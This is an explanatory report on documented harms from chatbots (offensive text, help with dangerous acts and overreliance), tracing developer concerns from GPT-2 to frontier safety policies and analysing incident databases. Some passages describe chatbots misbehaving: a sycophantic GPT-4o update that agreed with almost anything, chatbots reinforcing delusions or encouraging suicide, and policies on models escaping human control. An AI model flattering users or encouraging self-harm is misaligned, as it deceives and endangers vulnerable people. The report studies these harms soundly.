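# Documented harms from language models: offensive content, dangerous advice and overreliance

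## The three kinds of harm and what counts as documented

A language model is a computer system that learns from very large amounts of text and writes by predicting which words are likely to come next. A chatbot is a language model that holds a conversation with users, replying to each question or remark they type. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), a test plan from a nonprofit engineering association, describes such systems as models trained for "open-ended conversations on a variety of topics". The same chatbot may therefore get questions about tax returns, chest pains, explosives and divorce from people its makers never meet.

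The public has worried mainly that chatbots produce offensive text, that they help people do dangerous things, and that people believe them when they are wrong. These problems harm people in different ways, and evidence of one often isn't evidence of another.

### What the terms cover

Offensive content is output that is hateful, abusive, demeaning to a group, or sexual when nobody wanted it. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), an early catalogue of possible harms, gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot what to do tomorrow and gets back a string of slurs. It also notes that hate speech has no agreed definition. "Queer" was long a slur, but many of the people it targeted have since reclaimed it, so the same sentence can be an insult or a self-description depending on the speaker. Developers decide what counts as offensive in their own products by writing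 lists of categories. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026), an audit of 17 such lists, quotes OpenAI's definition of hate as content that "expresses, incites, or promotes hate" on grounds such as race, gender or ethnicity.

Dangerous assistance is information or encouragement that helps a person carry out an act intended to hurt others or themselves. For example, a chatbot might help a man find a former partner's new address when he wants to frighten her. Such answers are usually dangerous because they are accurate. Llama Guard, Meta's filter for chatbot conversations, covers responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse" violent crimes, and the MLCommons plan uses the same three verbs.

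Overreliance is accepting or acting on a model's output when that output is wrong. For example, a user asks whether rice left out overnight is safe to eat, the chatbot says yes, and the user eats it. The wrong output may be a hallucination, which is a false statement presented as fact, such as an invented source. It may also result from sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

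Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that overreliance is a behavior, usually unintended, whereas trust is a state of mind. A programmer in a hurry can distrust a model and still paste in its insecure code. They also distinguish overreliance, a single failure of judgment, from overdependence, a lasting habit of letting the model do one's thinking. One persistent difficulty they note is that advice about whether to leave a husband, unlike a medical answer, can't be checked against established knowledge. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) calls the rejection of correct output underreliance and argues that it can do as much harm as overreliance.

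### Dangerous advice, and cases that involve both

"Dangerous advice" can mean dangerous assistance, which is help for someone who intends harm, or overreliance, which is following bad advice in good faith. The distinction depends on the user's purpose rather than the topic. For example, a question about how much of a medicine is too much may come from a worried parent or from someone planning a suicide. The MLCommons plan describes three hypothetical types of user (a typical adult, a malicious user and a user at risk of self-harm), but notes that few people fit only one type and that a user's intent is not always clear from a message.

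Dangerous assistance and overreliance are hard to separate in cases involving suicide or delusion. A chatbot may agree for weeks with a user's false belief that his family is plotting against him, and then encourage him to attack them. This report counts such a case once and classifies it by the act that caused the injury. If the person meant to hurt himself or someone else, and the model gave information for the act or encouraged it, the case is dangerous assistance, whatever came before it. If the person meant no harm, or if the model reinforced a false belief but had no part in the act itself, the case is overreliance. A suicide that a chatbot encouraged is therefore classified as dangerous assistance. If a man spends his savings on a worthless invention because a chatbot praised it, the case is classified as overreliance.

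Existing schemes tend to do the same. Llama Guard has one category for "intentional self-harm" and another for specialised financial, medical or legal advice. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which sorts 1,901 AI incidents, assigns each incident a single layer of harm and has coders judge misuse by the use that led to the harm, whether or not the system worked. Another reason to put encouraged or assisted suicides under dangerous assistance is that they need not involve reliance on a falsehood. The 2021 catalogue considers a model that truthfully answers a question about reliable ways to die, and that answer may contribute to a death.

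A drawback of the rule is that it puts some people who began with no wish to hurt anyone in the same category as people who planned harm. In another invented exchange from the catalogue, a user asks about constant fights with his wife, and the model cites a fabricated study in which "physical escalation" helps. If he then hits her, he has believed a hallucination and the model has encouraged violence. The case counts as dangerous assistance, but a fair account of it also has to mention the false study. When the evidence leaves intention unclear, the default category is overreliance. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, similarly treats intention as a spectrum and assumes that borderline harms were unintentional unless evidence suggests otherwise.

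### From output to injury

Offensive content from a language model does harm when someone reads it. The reader may be the user or, if somebody posts the text, a member of the group it describes. (Incitement to violence is an exception, since its victims are physically harmed only if a reader acts.) The harm from reading offensive content is hard to document because it is often intangible. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) separates tangible harm, such as a broken arm or lost income, from intangible harm, which outsiders usually cannot observe. A child who watches a violent video may cry, but could also be harmed without crying. The paper's annotators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology disagreed more often about intangible harm than tangible harm. When they applied the scheme to real reports, they stopped trying to separate intangible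 harm that had happened from intangible harm that might happen.

Dangerous assistance causes harm only when a user acts on it, and the victim is often someone who never saw the conversation. The user may give up, make a mistake or get caught. They might also have found the same instructions in a library, so researchers ask about uplift, which is how much a model improves someone's success at a dangerous task compared with other resources, such as web search.

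Overreliance also causes harm through a person's actions, though that person doesn't intend any harm. A patient who reads a wrong dose and takes it harms herself. When a professional relies on the output, the harm tends to fall on someone else, such as a doctor's patient or a lawyer's client. Each additional person between the output and the injury can catch the mistake if they check.

### The arithmetic

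Because an injury needs every step to happen, the probabilities multiply:

harm per conversation = P(bad output) × P(acted on, given the output) × P(injury, given the act), less what would have happened without the model

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 conversation in 100 contains a bad output, users act on 1 in 5 of those outputs, and 1 in 1,000 of those acts ends in an injury. A million conversations then contain 10,000 bad outputs, which lead to 2,000 acts and 2 injuries. If one of the two injured people would have come to the same harm after a web search, the model has added 1 injury per million conversations. The net number can be negative if the model's good answers prevent more injuries than its bad ones cause. For offensive content, the calculation omits the share of outputs that users act on, because reading the content is enough to cause harm.

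*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) uses the first two factors of this formula but does not estimate injury. It multiplies how often a model words wrong answers confidently by how often people rely on confident wording, about 65% of the time on average. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, the product implied that people would rely on incorrect responses 40% of the time.

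The factors are also related. The 2021 catalogue argues that a model that is right 99% of the time may be a greater hazard than one that is right half the time, because people will come to rely on the better one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each model gives a million answers. If the worse model is wrong 50% of the time and users act on 1% of its errors, they act on 5,000 errors. If the better model is wrong 1% of the time and users act on 80% of its errors, they act on 8,000. A falling error rate is therefore weak evidence of falling harm unless someone has also measured reliance.

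Most safety tests measure only the first factor, and in an artificial setting. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that sends chatbots prompts designed to draw out bad responses in 12 categories of hazard, one prompt and one reply at a time. The results show how a system responds to such prompts, but not what share of ordinary conversations go wrong. Lawsuits start from an injury and don't provide the total number of conversations or users needed to calculate a rate. The formula also treats a death and a day's sickness alike unless it is applied to each separately, so severity has to be considered alongside probability.

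### Four levels of proof

A claim that a chatbot harmed someone can rest on more or less, and it helps to ask how far up this ladder the evidence goes:

1. The output occurred.
2. Someone acted on it.
3. Injury followed.
4. The model made the difference.

For example, a patient might ask a chatbot how much of a medicine to take and be told the wrong dose. A saved copy of the conversation meets the first level of documentation. Her pill count shows that she took that dose, and her hospital record shows that it made her ill. No document shows whether she would have taken the right dose if she had read the leaflet instead.

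Many famous examples stop at the first level. In one, a group of medical practitioners tested a chatbot built on GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, by asking whether a fictitious patient should kill themselves. The chatbot gave the alarming reply "I think you should", but no real patient was involved.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, uses a strict and useful test for the second level, which requires explicit evidence that the user acted because of something the AI said or did in the conversation. "I sent the email you wrote and it backfired" meets the test. A user who mentions a terrible decision last week without connecting it to the AI does not meet it, nor does one who acted first and then came to the chatbot for help. Even when a case meets the test, the evidence is the user's own belief about the cause, and people can be wrong about why they did something.

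The fourth level concerns the counterfactual, or what would have happened if the person had not used the model. Courts apply much the same test. As *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) explains, liability requires the defendant to be the "but-for" cause of the injury, the one without which it would not have happened. Hoffmann and Frase require this of every AI harm, though the AI need not be the sole cause. They did not count a 2017 crash in Delhi, in which a driverless metro train hit a wall, because they blamed staff who had failed to apply the brakes. They did count a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian, because its software struggled to recognise jaywalkers as pedestrians. Chatbot cases are harder than either because a person's decision comes between the model's output and the harm. Controlled trials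 can provide a comparison by having some participants work without the model, but no ethics committee would let a trial continue until someone was seriously injured.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines the OECD's terms. An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm may be to health (including mental health), critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. Hate speech counts as a violation of rights. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

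A near miss falls between actual harm and a fault that could cause harm later. Hoffmann and Frase illustrate the difference with a self-driving car that runs a red light. If the car hits a pedestrian, harm has occurred. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, it is a near miss. If the crossing is empty, nobody was in immediate danger, but the fault could still hurt someone another day. With a chatbot, a near miss would be recommending a wrong dose that a pharmacist catches before the patient takes it.

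Institutions classify near misses differently. The OECD counts them as hazards. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, counts "an alleged harm or near harm event" as an incident, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, find a similar split in legislation. The EU's AI Act limits "serious incident" to harm that has happened, while California's SB 53 also covers certain deceptive behaviour by a model that raises the risk of catastrophe, even if no one has been harmed. The pharmacist's catch would be a hazard under the OECD's definition and an incident in the AI Incident Database, so totals from different databases can't be compared directly.

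The database's definition includes the word "alleged". Even a detailed legal complaint is an allegation, and so is a newspaper interview with a grieving family. A finding requires a court, coroner or regulator to weigh the evidence and rule on it, and an out-of-court settlement usually ends a case without one. Some incident records mark the difference. Sidhu and colleagues describe a scheme that labels each suspected technical cause "known" or "potential". A finding may also cover fewer levels of the ladder than an allegation. A complaint may allege all four, while a judge may rule only that the chatbot produced a false statement and leave open whether it harmed anyone.

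## What developers and researchers expected, and how their concerns shifted

A forecast is weaker evidence of harm than an allegation, because the harm it describes hasn't happened. But it does show what informed people feared at the time, and sometimes what they overlooked. The documents only loosely fit the usual account, in which developers worried first about offensive text, then about help with dangerous acts, and more recently about users who trust a chatbot too much or depend on it emotionally.

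### Fake news and the release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model, GPT-2, but released only a much smaller version of it, and said it wasn't sure this decision was right. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists four possible malicious uses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or faked posts on social media, and automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money).

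GPT-2 wrote poorly by later standards. It needed a few tries to produce a good passage, succeeded about half the time even on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and sometimes described fires burning under water. It was no use as an adviser, and OpenAI gave no warning about users who might believe its answers. OpenAI expected the victims to be people who would come across the text elsewhere without knowing that a machine wrote it. That concern is closer to dangerous assistance than to offensive content, because someone who meant to deceive would be using the model to do it. Abusive posts came third on OpenAI's list of possible misuses, in the same item as faked posts.

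OpenAI then released larger versions in stages so that outsiders could study each one before the next came out. By August 2019, its partners at Cornell University had tested whether readers believed the model's articles. OpenAI reported that 72% of one group judged them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute retrained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. Despite these findings, OpenAI released the full model in November. One reason it gave was that readers found the full model's text only slightly more credible than the next largest version's, scoring it 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72. The company also said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some discussion of spam and phishing.

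These experiments showed that GPT-2 could produce convincing text and propaganda, which is the first level of proof, but not that it had fooled anyone outside a study. The lack of known misuse doesn't show the fear was wrong either, since nine months is a short time and OpenAI admitted it could not be aware of every threat.

### Two catalogues from 2021

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) used "stochastic parrot" to mean a system that stitches words together by probability without any reference to meaning. The paper discussed the environmental impact and financial cost of language models before any harm from the text itself. It next discussed training data, because text from the internet overrepresents the views of people who already hold power, and then the loss of research effort on other approaches to language.

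When they turned to harmful text, they began with stereotypes and slurs, which can hurt the people described and encourage other readers to discriminate. They also described how extremists could fill a message board with machine-written posts so that a recruit feels surrounded by like-minded people. As an example of misplaced trust, they cited a real case in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. The software wasn't a chatbot, but acting on its mistranslation was still overreliance.

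Their example of "dangerous knowledge" was advice on avoiding tax. They assumed that people asking for such advice would know the answer wasn't credible and would use it only as a clue for their own searches. Two years later, OpenAI was testing what information its model could give about chemical weapons.

The other catalogue, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, came from researchers at the AI company DeepMind. It sorts 21 risks into six areas and lists discrimination and toxic language first. It covers dangerous information under "information hazards," which are true statements that can do damage, such as a secret weakness in NASA's security, and under "malicious uses," which include scams and malware. Weapons come up mainly as something a model might write computer code for. Trust in wrong output appears under misinformation and under the effects of talking to a machine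 that seems human.

The researchers labelled risks "observed" or "anticipated". They labelled every risk in the toxicity area as observed, along with harm from bad medical or legal advice. All four malicious uses were only anticipated, as was overreliance on chatbots that seem human. To illustrate overreliance, they invented an exchange in which an anxious user asks for a therapist or a friend and the chatbot replies that it is a fully qualified practitioner. This is close to what people worried about in 2025. The researchers argued that people respond socially to a human-like chatbot even when they know what it is, and so may trust it more than they should.

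Two of the risks were labelled "observed" because models had shown faults, though nobody had observed a user coming to harm. For bad medical advice, the example was the test in which GPT-3 gave its alarming answer about a fictitious patient. For the risk that a model might lead users into unethical acts, the evidence was that models scored badly on tests of moral judgment.

### What OpenAI met when people used GPT-3

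In June 2020 OpenAI began letting developers build their own applications on GPT-3 through an interface. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) compares what the company had feared with what its staff later saw, which makes it an unusually good check on the early forecasts.

OpenAI concluded that misuse "often comes in different forms than we feared most". It had built its usage rules and detection systems around risks such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, a related model that writes computer code. It then stopped "hundreds of actors" who were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, some of which it hadn't anticipated and others it had expected to be rare. Its two examples are spam promoting dubious medical products and the roleplaying of racist fantasies.

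Both examples are ordinary. The GPT-2 list had included spam three years earlier, as its last item. Medical spam injures someone only if a reader believes it and acts on it, for example by buying a useless remedy instead of seeing a doctor. A racist fantasy is offensive content that the user asked for, and if it stays private, it's hard to say whom it harmed.

Earlier influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion) had employed people to write long misleading articles. OpenAI expected GPT-3 to be misused in the same way, so it capped the length of the model's output. A pilot study then found that the caps had little effect on how often users broke the rules, and OpenAI came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading content could be the greater risk.

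OpenAI also found existing safety tests inadequate. Some covered only a narrow problem, such as gender bias about occupations, while others grouped different harms together as "toxicity". The tests could also miss erotic content, which OpenAI had found to be associated with misuse. The company admitted that it had first thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project and had filtered toxic text from the training data less aggressively than it might have. It also admitted that it had been slow to act on some misuse for which it had no clear policy.

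The post doesn't break down the "hundreds of actors" by type, compare them with the total number of users or report any injuries. OpenAI said it was looking for ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year. A company's search for rule-breakers will also find spammers but miss an honest customer who believed a false answer, because that customer broke no rule. The post is therefore good evidence that the early focus on disinformation was too narrow, but it provides almost no evidence about overreliance.

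Spam soon became a more prominent concern. *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), a joint statement by the developers OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs, gives spam, fraud and astroturfing (faking grassroots support) as its examples of misuse. It then lists bias and insecure code as unintentional harms. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft supplied statements of support.

### Twelve risks of GPT-4

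OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, released with the model in March 2023, lists 12 risks, with hallucinations first, harmful content second, weapons fifth and overreliance last. OpenAI noted that it wasn't ranking the risks and that the categories overlap. "Harmful content", for instance, includes hateful and erotic text but also encouragement of self-harm and material useful for planning attacks.

OpenAI had experts put the same questions about nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate. But many of its answers were too vague to use or contained errors that could delay an attacker, and the testers couldn't get it to design new biochemical substances. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 was not enough to build a weapon, partly because the materials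 and equipment are hard to get. The testers did not estimate how likely anyone was to use the model this way.

OpenAI gave overreliance its own passage and expected the problem to grow with "model capability and reach". The DeepMind catalogue had similarly argued that people come to rely on a more accurate model. By this argument, GPT-4's improvement over its predecessor at avoiding false statements, 19 percentage points on one internal test, was also a risk. Some early studies suggested that users come to trust a model that hedges, so caution could increase overreliance too. OpenAI mentioned sycophancy only in a footnote, warning that it can worsen as models grow.

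OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse requests for help with attacks, but it addressed overreliance mostly through documentation, cautious wording and advice to the developers who would build products on the model.

### Thresholds for catastrophe

In September 2023, AI companies began publishing frontier safety policies. Typically, a company names a dangerous ability, tests whether its models are approaching it, and promises stronger safeguards or a halt if they are. Anthropic's policy, for example, sets one threshold at the point where a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) states that the company can release only models that score "medium" or below after safeguards.

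METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 policies that existed in December of that year. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to the paper's list of threats, 11 policies cover biological or chemical weapons, 11 cover cyberattacks or malware, and eight cover models that speed up AI research, act with advanced autonomy or escape human control. Two mention manipulation, two mention unlawful discrimination, and none lists overreliance or emotional dependence.

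Most of these policies leave out wrong answers because they deal only with severe or catastrophic harm. Companies look at other problems elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, from February 2025, reports tests for harmful content, hallucinations and bias. The policies still show which dangers companies were prepared to delay a product over, because their thresholds come with a promise to act, which tests usually lack.

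### Flattery and dependence

Concern about emotional attachment predates the lawsuits that made it prominent. In its 2024 document on GPT-4o, OpenAI raised the possibility that vulnerable users would form unhealthy attachments to the model, according to a summary by ConductAtlas. Attachment differs from overreliance because a lonely person can become dependent on a chatbot even if it never tells them anything false.

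Flattery became a public issue in 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o to make it more personable and the model began to agree with almost anything. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Are large language models worth it?*, Carlini (2025) recalls showing examples of this behavior in his talks and saying that one could imagine it going very wrong. After parents sued OpenAI over their son's suicide, he wrote that "we no longer have to imagine" such an outcome.

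Carlini changed his own emphasis after spending nearly a decade on attacks that alter an image imperceptibly, so that a computer mistakes a cat for guacamole. He doesn't regret the work, but he told an audience of language-model researchers that this problem had turned out not to matter much in practice. He works at Anthropic and says readers should allow for his financial interest. He also rejects the idea that present and future harms compete for attention. He compares them to the harms of a coal plant, where people nearby complain about soot and people far away worry about the climate, and he thinks the two groups should be allies.

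By 2026 researchers were also measuring such effects in real conversations, as *Who's in Charge?* did.

### Did the concerns come in phases?

Sorted by type of harm, the main documents look like this:

| Document | Offensive content | Dangerous assistance | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on GPT-2, 2019 | Abusive posts | Fake news, impersonation, phishing | Absent |
| Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021 | Stereotypes, slurs | Extremist recruitment | Arrest after a mistranslation |
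| DeepMind catalogue, 2021 | Toxic language | Scams, malware | Bad medical advice, trust in human-like chatbots |
| OpenAI on GPT-3, 2022 | Racist roleplay | Disinformation, malware, medical spam | Incorrect answers, in passing |
| OpenAI on GPT-4, 2023 | Hateful and erotic text | Weapons, planning attacks | A section of its own |
| Company policies in METR, 2025 | Discrimination, in two of 12 | Weapons, cyberattacks | Absent |

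Offensive content stayed on the lists of risks. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a large database of published AI risks, started from an updated version of the DeepMind catalogue, in which the first of six areas was still discrimination, hate speech and exclusion. Overreliance was listed by 2021, well before the phase in which it supposedly became a concern. Dangerous assistance came first in 2019, although its typical example changed from a fake news article to a biological weapon.

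The three-phase account works better as a description of which concerns received the most emphasis. The first phase, offensive content, fits the public failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which posted hate speech in 2016. Weapons and cyberattacks dominated company commitments after 2023, and flattery and dependence became much more prominent in 2025.

### Why the emphasis moved

Concerns shifted partly because the models got better. GPT-2 was a threat mainly because it could produce text cheaply and in bulk. Once GPT-4 could save an expert hours of research on weapons, it was worth testing for that kind of help. But better models also make more believable mistakes, so overreliance should have moved up the lists of concerns too. It stayed out of the company policies, so better models can't fully explain the shift.

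The late attention to dependence probably had more to do with how many people used the models. GPT-3 began as a private test for developers, and few members of the public could talk to it directly. Dependence takes time to develop, and it becomes visible only when many people use the same system. Carlini makes a related point about suicide, arguing that although OpenAI said its model behaved safely in almost all interactions, even a small failure rate among millions of vulnerable users means that someone dies.

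Companies had a commercial reason to reduce offensive and incorrect output. OpenAI reported in 2022 that developers overwhelmingly preferred versions of GPT-3 trained to follow the user's intentions, and these versions were also less likely to produce harmful or incorrect text. Companies had less reason to look for flattery, because users may enjoy it. Still, OpenAI named overreliance as a risk of its own product in 2023 and withdrew the flattering update in 2025, which would not be expected if it had acted only on commercial interest.

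Companies can also discourage criticism. According to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*, whose account is disputed, Google fired Timnit Gebru, who helped lead its ethics team, after she refused to take her name off the 2021 paper. The paper was still published.

It's harder to say how much the press contributed. MIT Technology Review's coverage of GPT-2 focused on the finding that readers believed the model's articles nearly as often as real ones, which kept attention on fake news. But to show that coverage drove the lists, someone would have to count stories by topic and check whether they came before the changes. There is better evidence for the influence of fashion among experts, because OpenAI admitted that its way of recruiting testers for GPT-4 probably favoured risks "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". If experts test for what their colleagues already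 worry about, each new list will tend to resemble the previous one.

Another view is that the meaning of "safety" has widened. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, start from the definition engineers use, in which a safe system poses no unacceptable risk to health, property or the environment. They argue that AI researchers and governments have stretched the word to cover other kinds of harm, including injustice and human extinction, and milder harms such as low mood. They don't say whether this is progress. A wider meaning can draw attention to neglected harms, but critics think it makes the term useless. The journalist Reed Albergotti, one of these critics, compares it to asking the US workplace safety agency to prevent discrimination and layoffs as well.

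The argument explains the vocabulary well. DeepMind's researchers classed slurs and stereotypes as "ethical and social risks" in 2021, and others now test for them as safety problems. The argument explains the order of events less well, because slurs, the milder harm, were on the lists before biological weapons. It also isn't needed to explain the alarm over suicides, since engineers have always treated a product that contributes to a death as unsafe.

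## What incident databases record

Incident databases collect cases in which an AI system has reportedly done harm or come close to it, so they offer a first check on forecasts about which risks will hurt people. Their uses include preventing repeats of past failures, spotting new risks, testing whether safeguards work and pricing insurance, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The paper also notes that as of July 2025 there was no agreed definition of an AI incident. This matters in practice, as one well-known database had reached about 1,800 entries by November 2026 and another had more than 19,000.

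### How a case gets in

The AI Incident Database (AIID), a project of the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, grew out of a spreadsheet. Its talk at a US government workshop, *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), recounts how the project weighed what to call its entries in 2018. "Accidents" and "failures" left out intentional harm, and "hazards" and "threats" weren't events. "Incident" covered both deliberate and accidental harm, and it implied that something had happened.

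Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide whether to admit it. They have no fixed definition of AI, so they accept or reject reports under a growing set of rules, as the AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* explains. Reports must describe an event, which excludes many submissions. For example, if a researcher shows that a chatbot would give a diabetic the wrong insulin dose, but no diabetic has asked, the report describes a risk rather than an event. Two years after the public launch, the editors had a backlog of submissions that they called "issues". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) traces this backlog to the short definition of an incident.

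*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) states that the database records "publicly documented allegations of harm or near harm" and does not rule on every factual claim. This is why so many of its titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly". An entry is therefore good evidence that someone made a public accusation. How well it shows that a model produced the output, or that the output led to injury, depends on the documents behind it.

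AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also relies on people to submit and review cases. Its definition of an incident, as quoted in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), requires a sudden event that becomes public and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. This can include a scandal, but it probably excludes harm that builds slowly, such as a habit that gradually makes someone worse at their job.

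At the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, software does the reading. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the process in use since November 2024:

1. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same happening into an "event". About 1,000 events a day have something to do with AI.
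2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
3. The models label each article separately. If most of an event's articles get a different label from the event itself, the event takes theirs.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary from the top three articles, and checks whether the monitor already has an entry for the same event.

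The OECD's incident monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. This is a serious weakness for chatbot cases, which tend to unfold slowly. A death, the family's lawsuit a year later and a ruling the year after that could become three entries unless the last step in the monitor's process links them.

The software also adds some odd entries to the OECD's monitor, *AIM*. In mid-November 2026 these included a warning about superintelligence by Geoffrey Hinton and other experts at a summit in Dublin, a US Federal Reserve survey in which 87% of market participants expressed concern about AI, and the case of a robot company that failed to pay its employees after its chief executive borrowed $4.6 million from it to buy a home. The software labelled the survey and the unpaid wages as hazards, on the grounds that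 harm could plausibly follow.

The OECD's software also distinguishes incidents from hazards unreliably. In Kastoria, Greece, scammers used an AI-generated voice to impersonate an elderly couple's daughter, but the mother noticed inconsistencies and locked one of the scammers in a room. Nobody lost any money. The OECD defines a near miss as a hazard, but the software classified the case as an incident because someone had attempted harm. It also counted a 12-hour Microsoft outage as an AI incident, although Microsoft denied that AI had caused the failure. Each entry includes the software's reasoning, so readers can catch mistakes like these.

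### What the totals count

The number of entries in the AI Incident Database doesn't show how many people were harmed, because each incident counts once regardless of its number of victims. Recent entries in mid-November 2026 included Incident 1825, in which a self-driving bus in Toyooka, Japan, hit a stone wall and hurt nobody, and Incident 1824, in which a romance scam ring in Taiwan allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people of at least NT$900 million (about US$28 million). A chatbot that misleads thousands of people in the same way might also appear only once.

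Incidents also differ from reports, since several articles may describe the same case. By May 2026, AIID had 6,173 reports and its incident numbers had just passed 1,470, which is roughly four reports per incident. Using the report total as a count of AI harms would therefore count many cases more than once.

The OECD monitor listed about 19,051 incidents and hazards in mid-November, up from about 17,048 when its latest entry was dated 16 September. That is about 34 new entries a day. At that pace, the monitor gains as many entries in eight weeks as AIID has numbered incidents since it began. Most of the gap must come from differences in method, because both databases cover the whole world and draw heavily on the news.

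AIID is also growing quickly. Globaia, which maintains a chart of selected AI incidents, cites Stanford's AI Index for a rise from fewer than 100 AIID incidents a year until 2022 to 362 in 2025. The database's own quarterly summaries show the increase continuing. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) covered 101 incident numbers for August to October 2025. Atherton's next summary covered 108, and the one for February to April 2026 covered 109, judging by where the numbering resumed in May. The count rose to 148 for May to July. The editors assigned another 210 between the July cut-off and mid-November, about three and a half months.

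More harm could produce a rise like this, but so could more reporters covering the subject, more volunteers, or editors working through old cases. The OECD's monitor shows incidents falling as a share of all AI news, even though they are getting more attention. In a 2026 conference talk, OECD researchers said the share was stable while the number of incidents rose. In either case, incidents have not grown faster than AI news overall.

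### Sorting the reports with a language model

AIID's editors don't impose one classification on every case, which makes trends hard to see. To make them easier to see, the MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to process AIID reports and assign each incident to one of seven broad areas of risk and one of 24 narrower ones. The tracker also records the apparent cause and the risk level under the EU AI Act, and rates the severity of ten types of harm.

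In the tracker, reports of discrimination and misinformation fell in 2025, while cases of "human-computer interaction", which includes overreliance, rose. This fits the greater concern about flattery and dependence that year. However, that concern could have produced some of the reports, since a family that has read about a chatbot lawsuit is more likely to look through a relative's conversations.

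The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) tested how reliably language models classify incidents. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports of 10 incidents and classified them separately, using the same instructions as the models. They then discussed their disagreements and reached a consensus, which the researchers compared with the classifications from eight language models.

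For severity, they measured agreement with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The score weights each disagreement between reviewers by the square of its size, so ratings of 1 and 4 for the same harm count nine times as much as ratings one point apart. Perfect agreement scores 1, and agreement no better than chance scores 0.

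The two reviewers had the same documents and instructions but often disagreed about severity, which is what most readers want to know about an incident. Their agreement on severity, corrected for chance, was 0.31, which is "fair" on the usual scale and means they disagreed 69% as much as they would have by chance. Their agreement on the EU's risk levels was higher, at 0.56. MIT attributes the disagreement to incomplete reports, the reviewers' different experience and categories that require judgment.

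Several models matched or beat the human score on severity, broad area of risk and cause, but they had an easier test. They were scored against a consensus the reviewers had reached through discussion, while each reviewer was scored against another person's first attempt. On the EU's risk levels, four of the eight models did worse than chance. The researchers had one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, suggest clearer instructions, after which it equalled or exceeded the human score on everything. But they developed those instructions on the same 10 incidents they used for the final score. MIT plans a larger study with some incidents held back, which would be a much fairer test.

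The pilot covered 10 incidents, so moving one to a different category changes the rate of exact agreement by 10 percentage points. The results give some reason to trust the tracker's broad categories, but hardly any reason to rely on its severity rating for a particular case.

### What 499 generative AI incidents had in common

Li and colleagues combined AIID and AIAAIC, kept the 499 incidents in which a generative AI system (one that produces text, images, audio or video) was at fault, and classified them by hand. They left out the OECD monitor because it selects incidents automatically and uses a broader definition. Two researchers practised together on a tenth of the cases, coded the rest independently and met to resolve disagreements. For each incident they recorded up to two harms, up to two groups of victims and every contributing failure.

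The most common failure was malicious use, in 198 incidents (40%). This covers fraud, disinformation, defamation, sexual images made without consent and security threats. Developers' questionable collection or use of data came next, with 86 incidents, followed by undisclosed or unwelcome use of AI, such as cheating by students, with 80. Hallucination appeared in 56 incidents (11%). Another 23 (5%) involved improper use, in which someone used AI for professional work without properly checking the result. Safety measures failed or backfired in 13 incidents.

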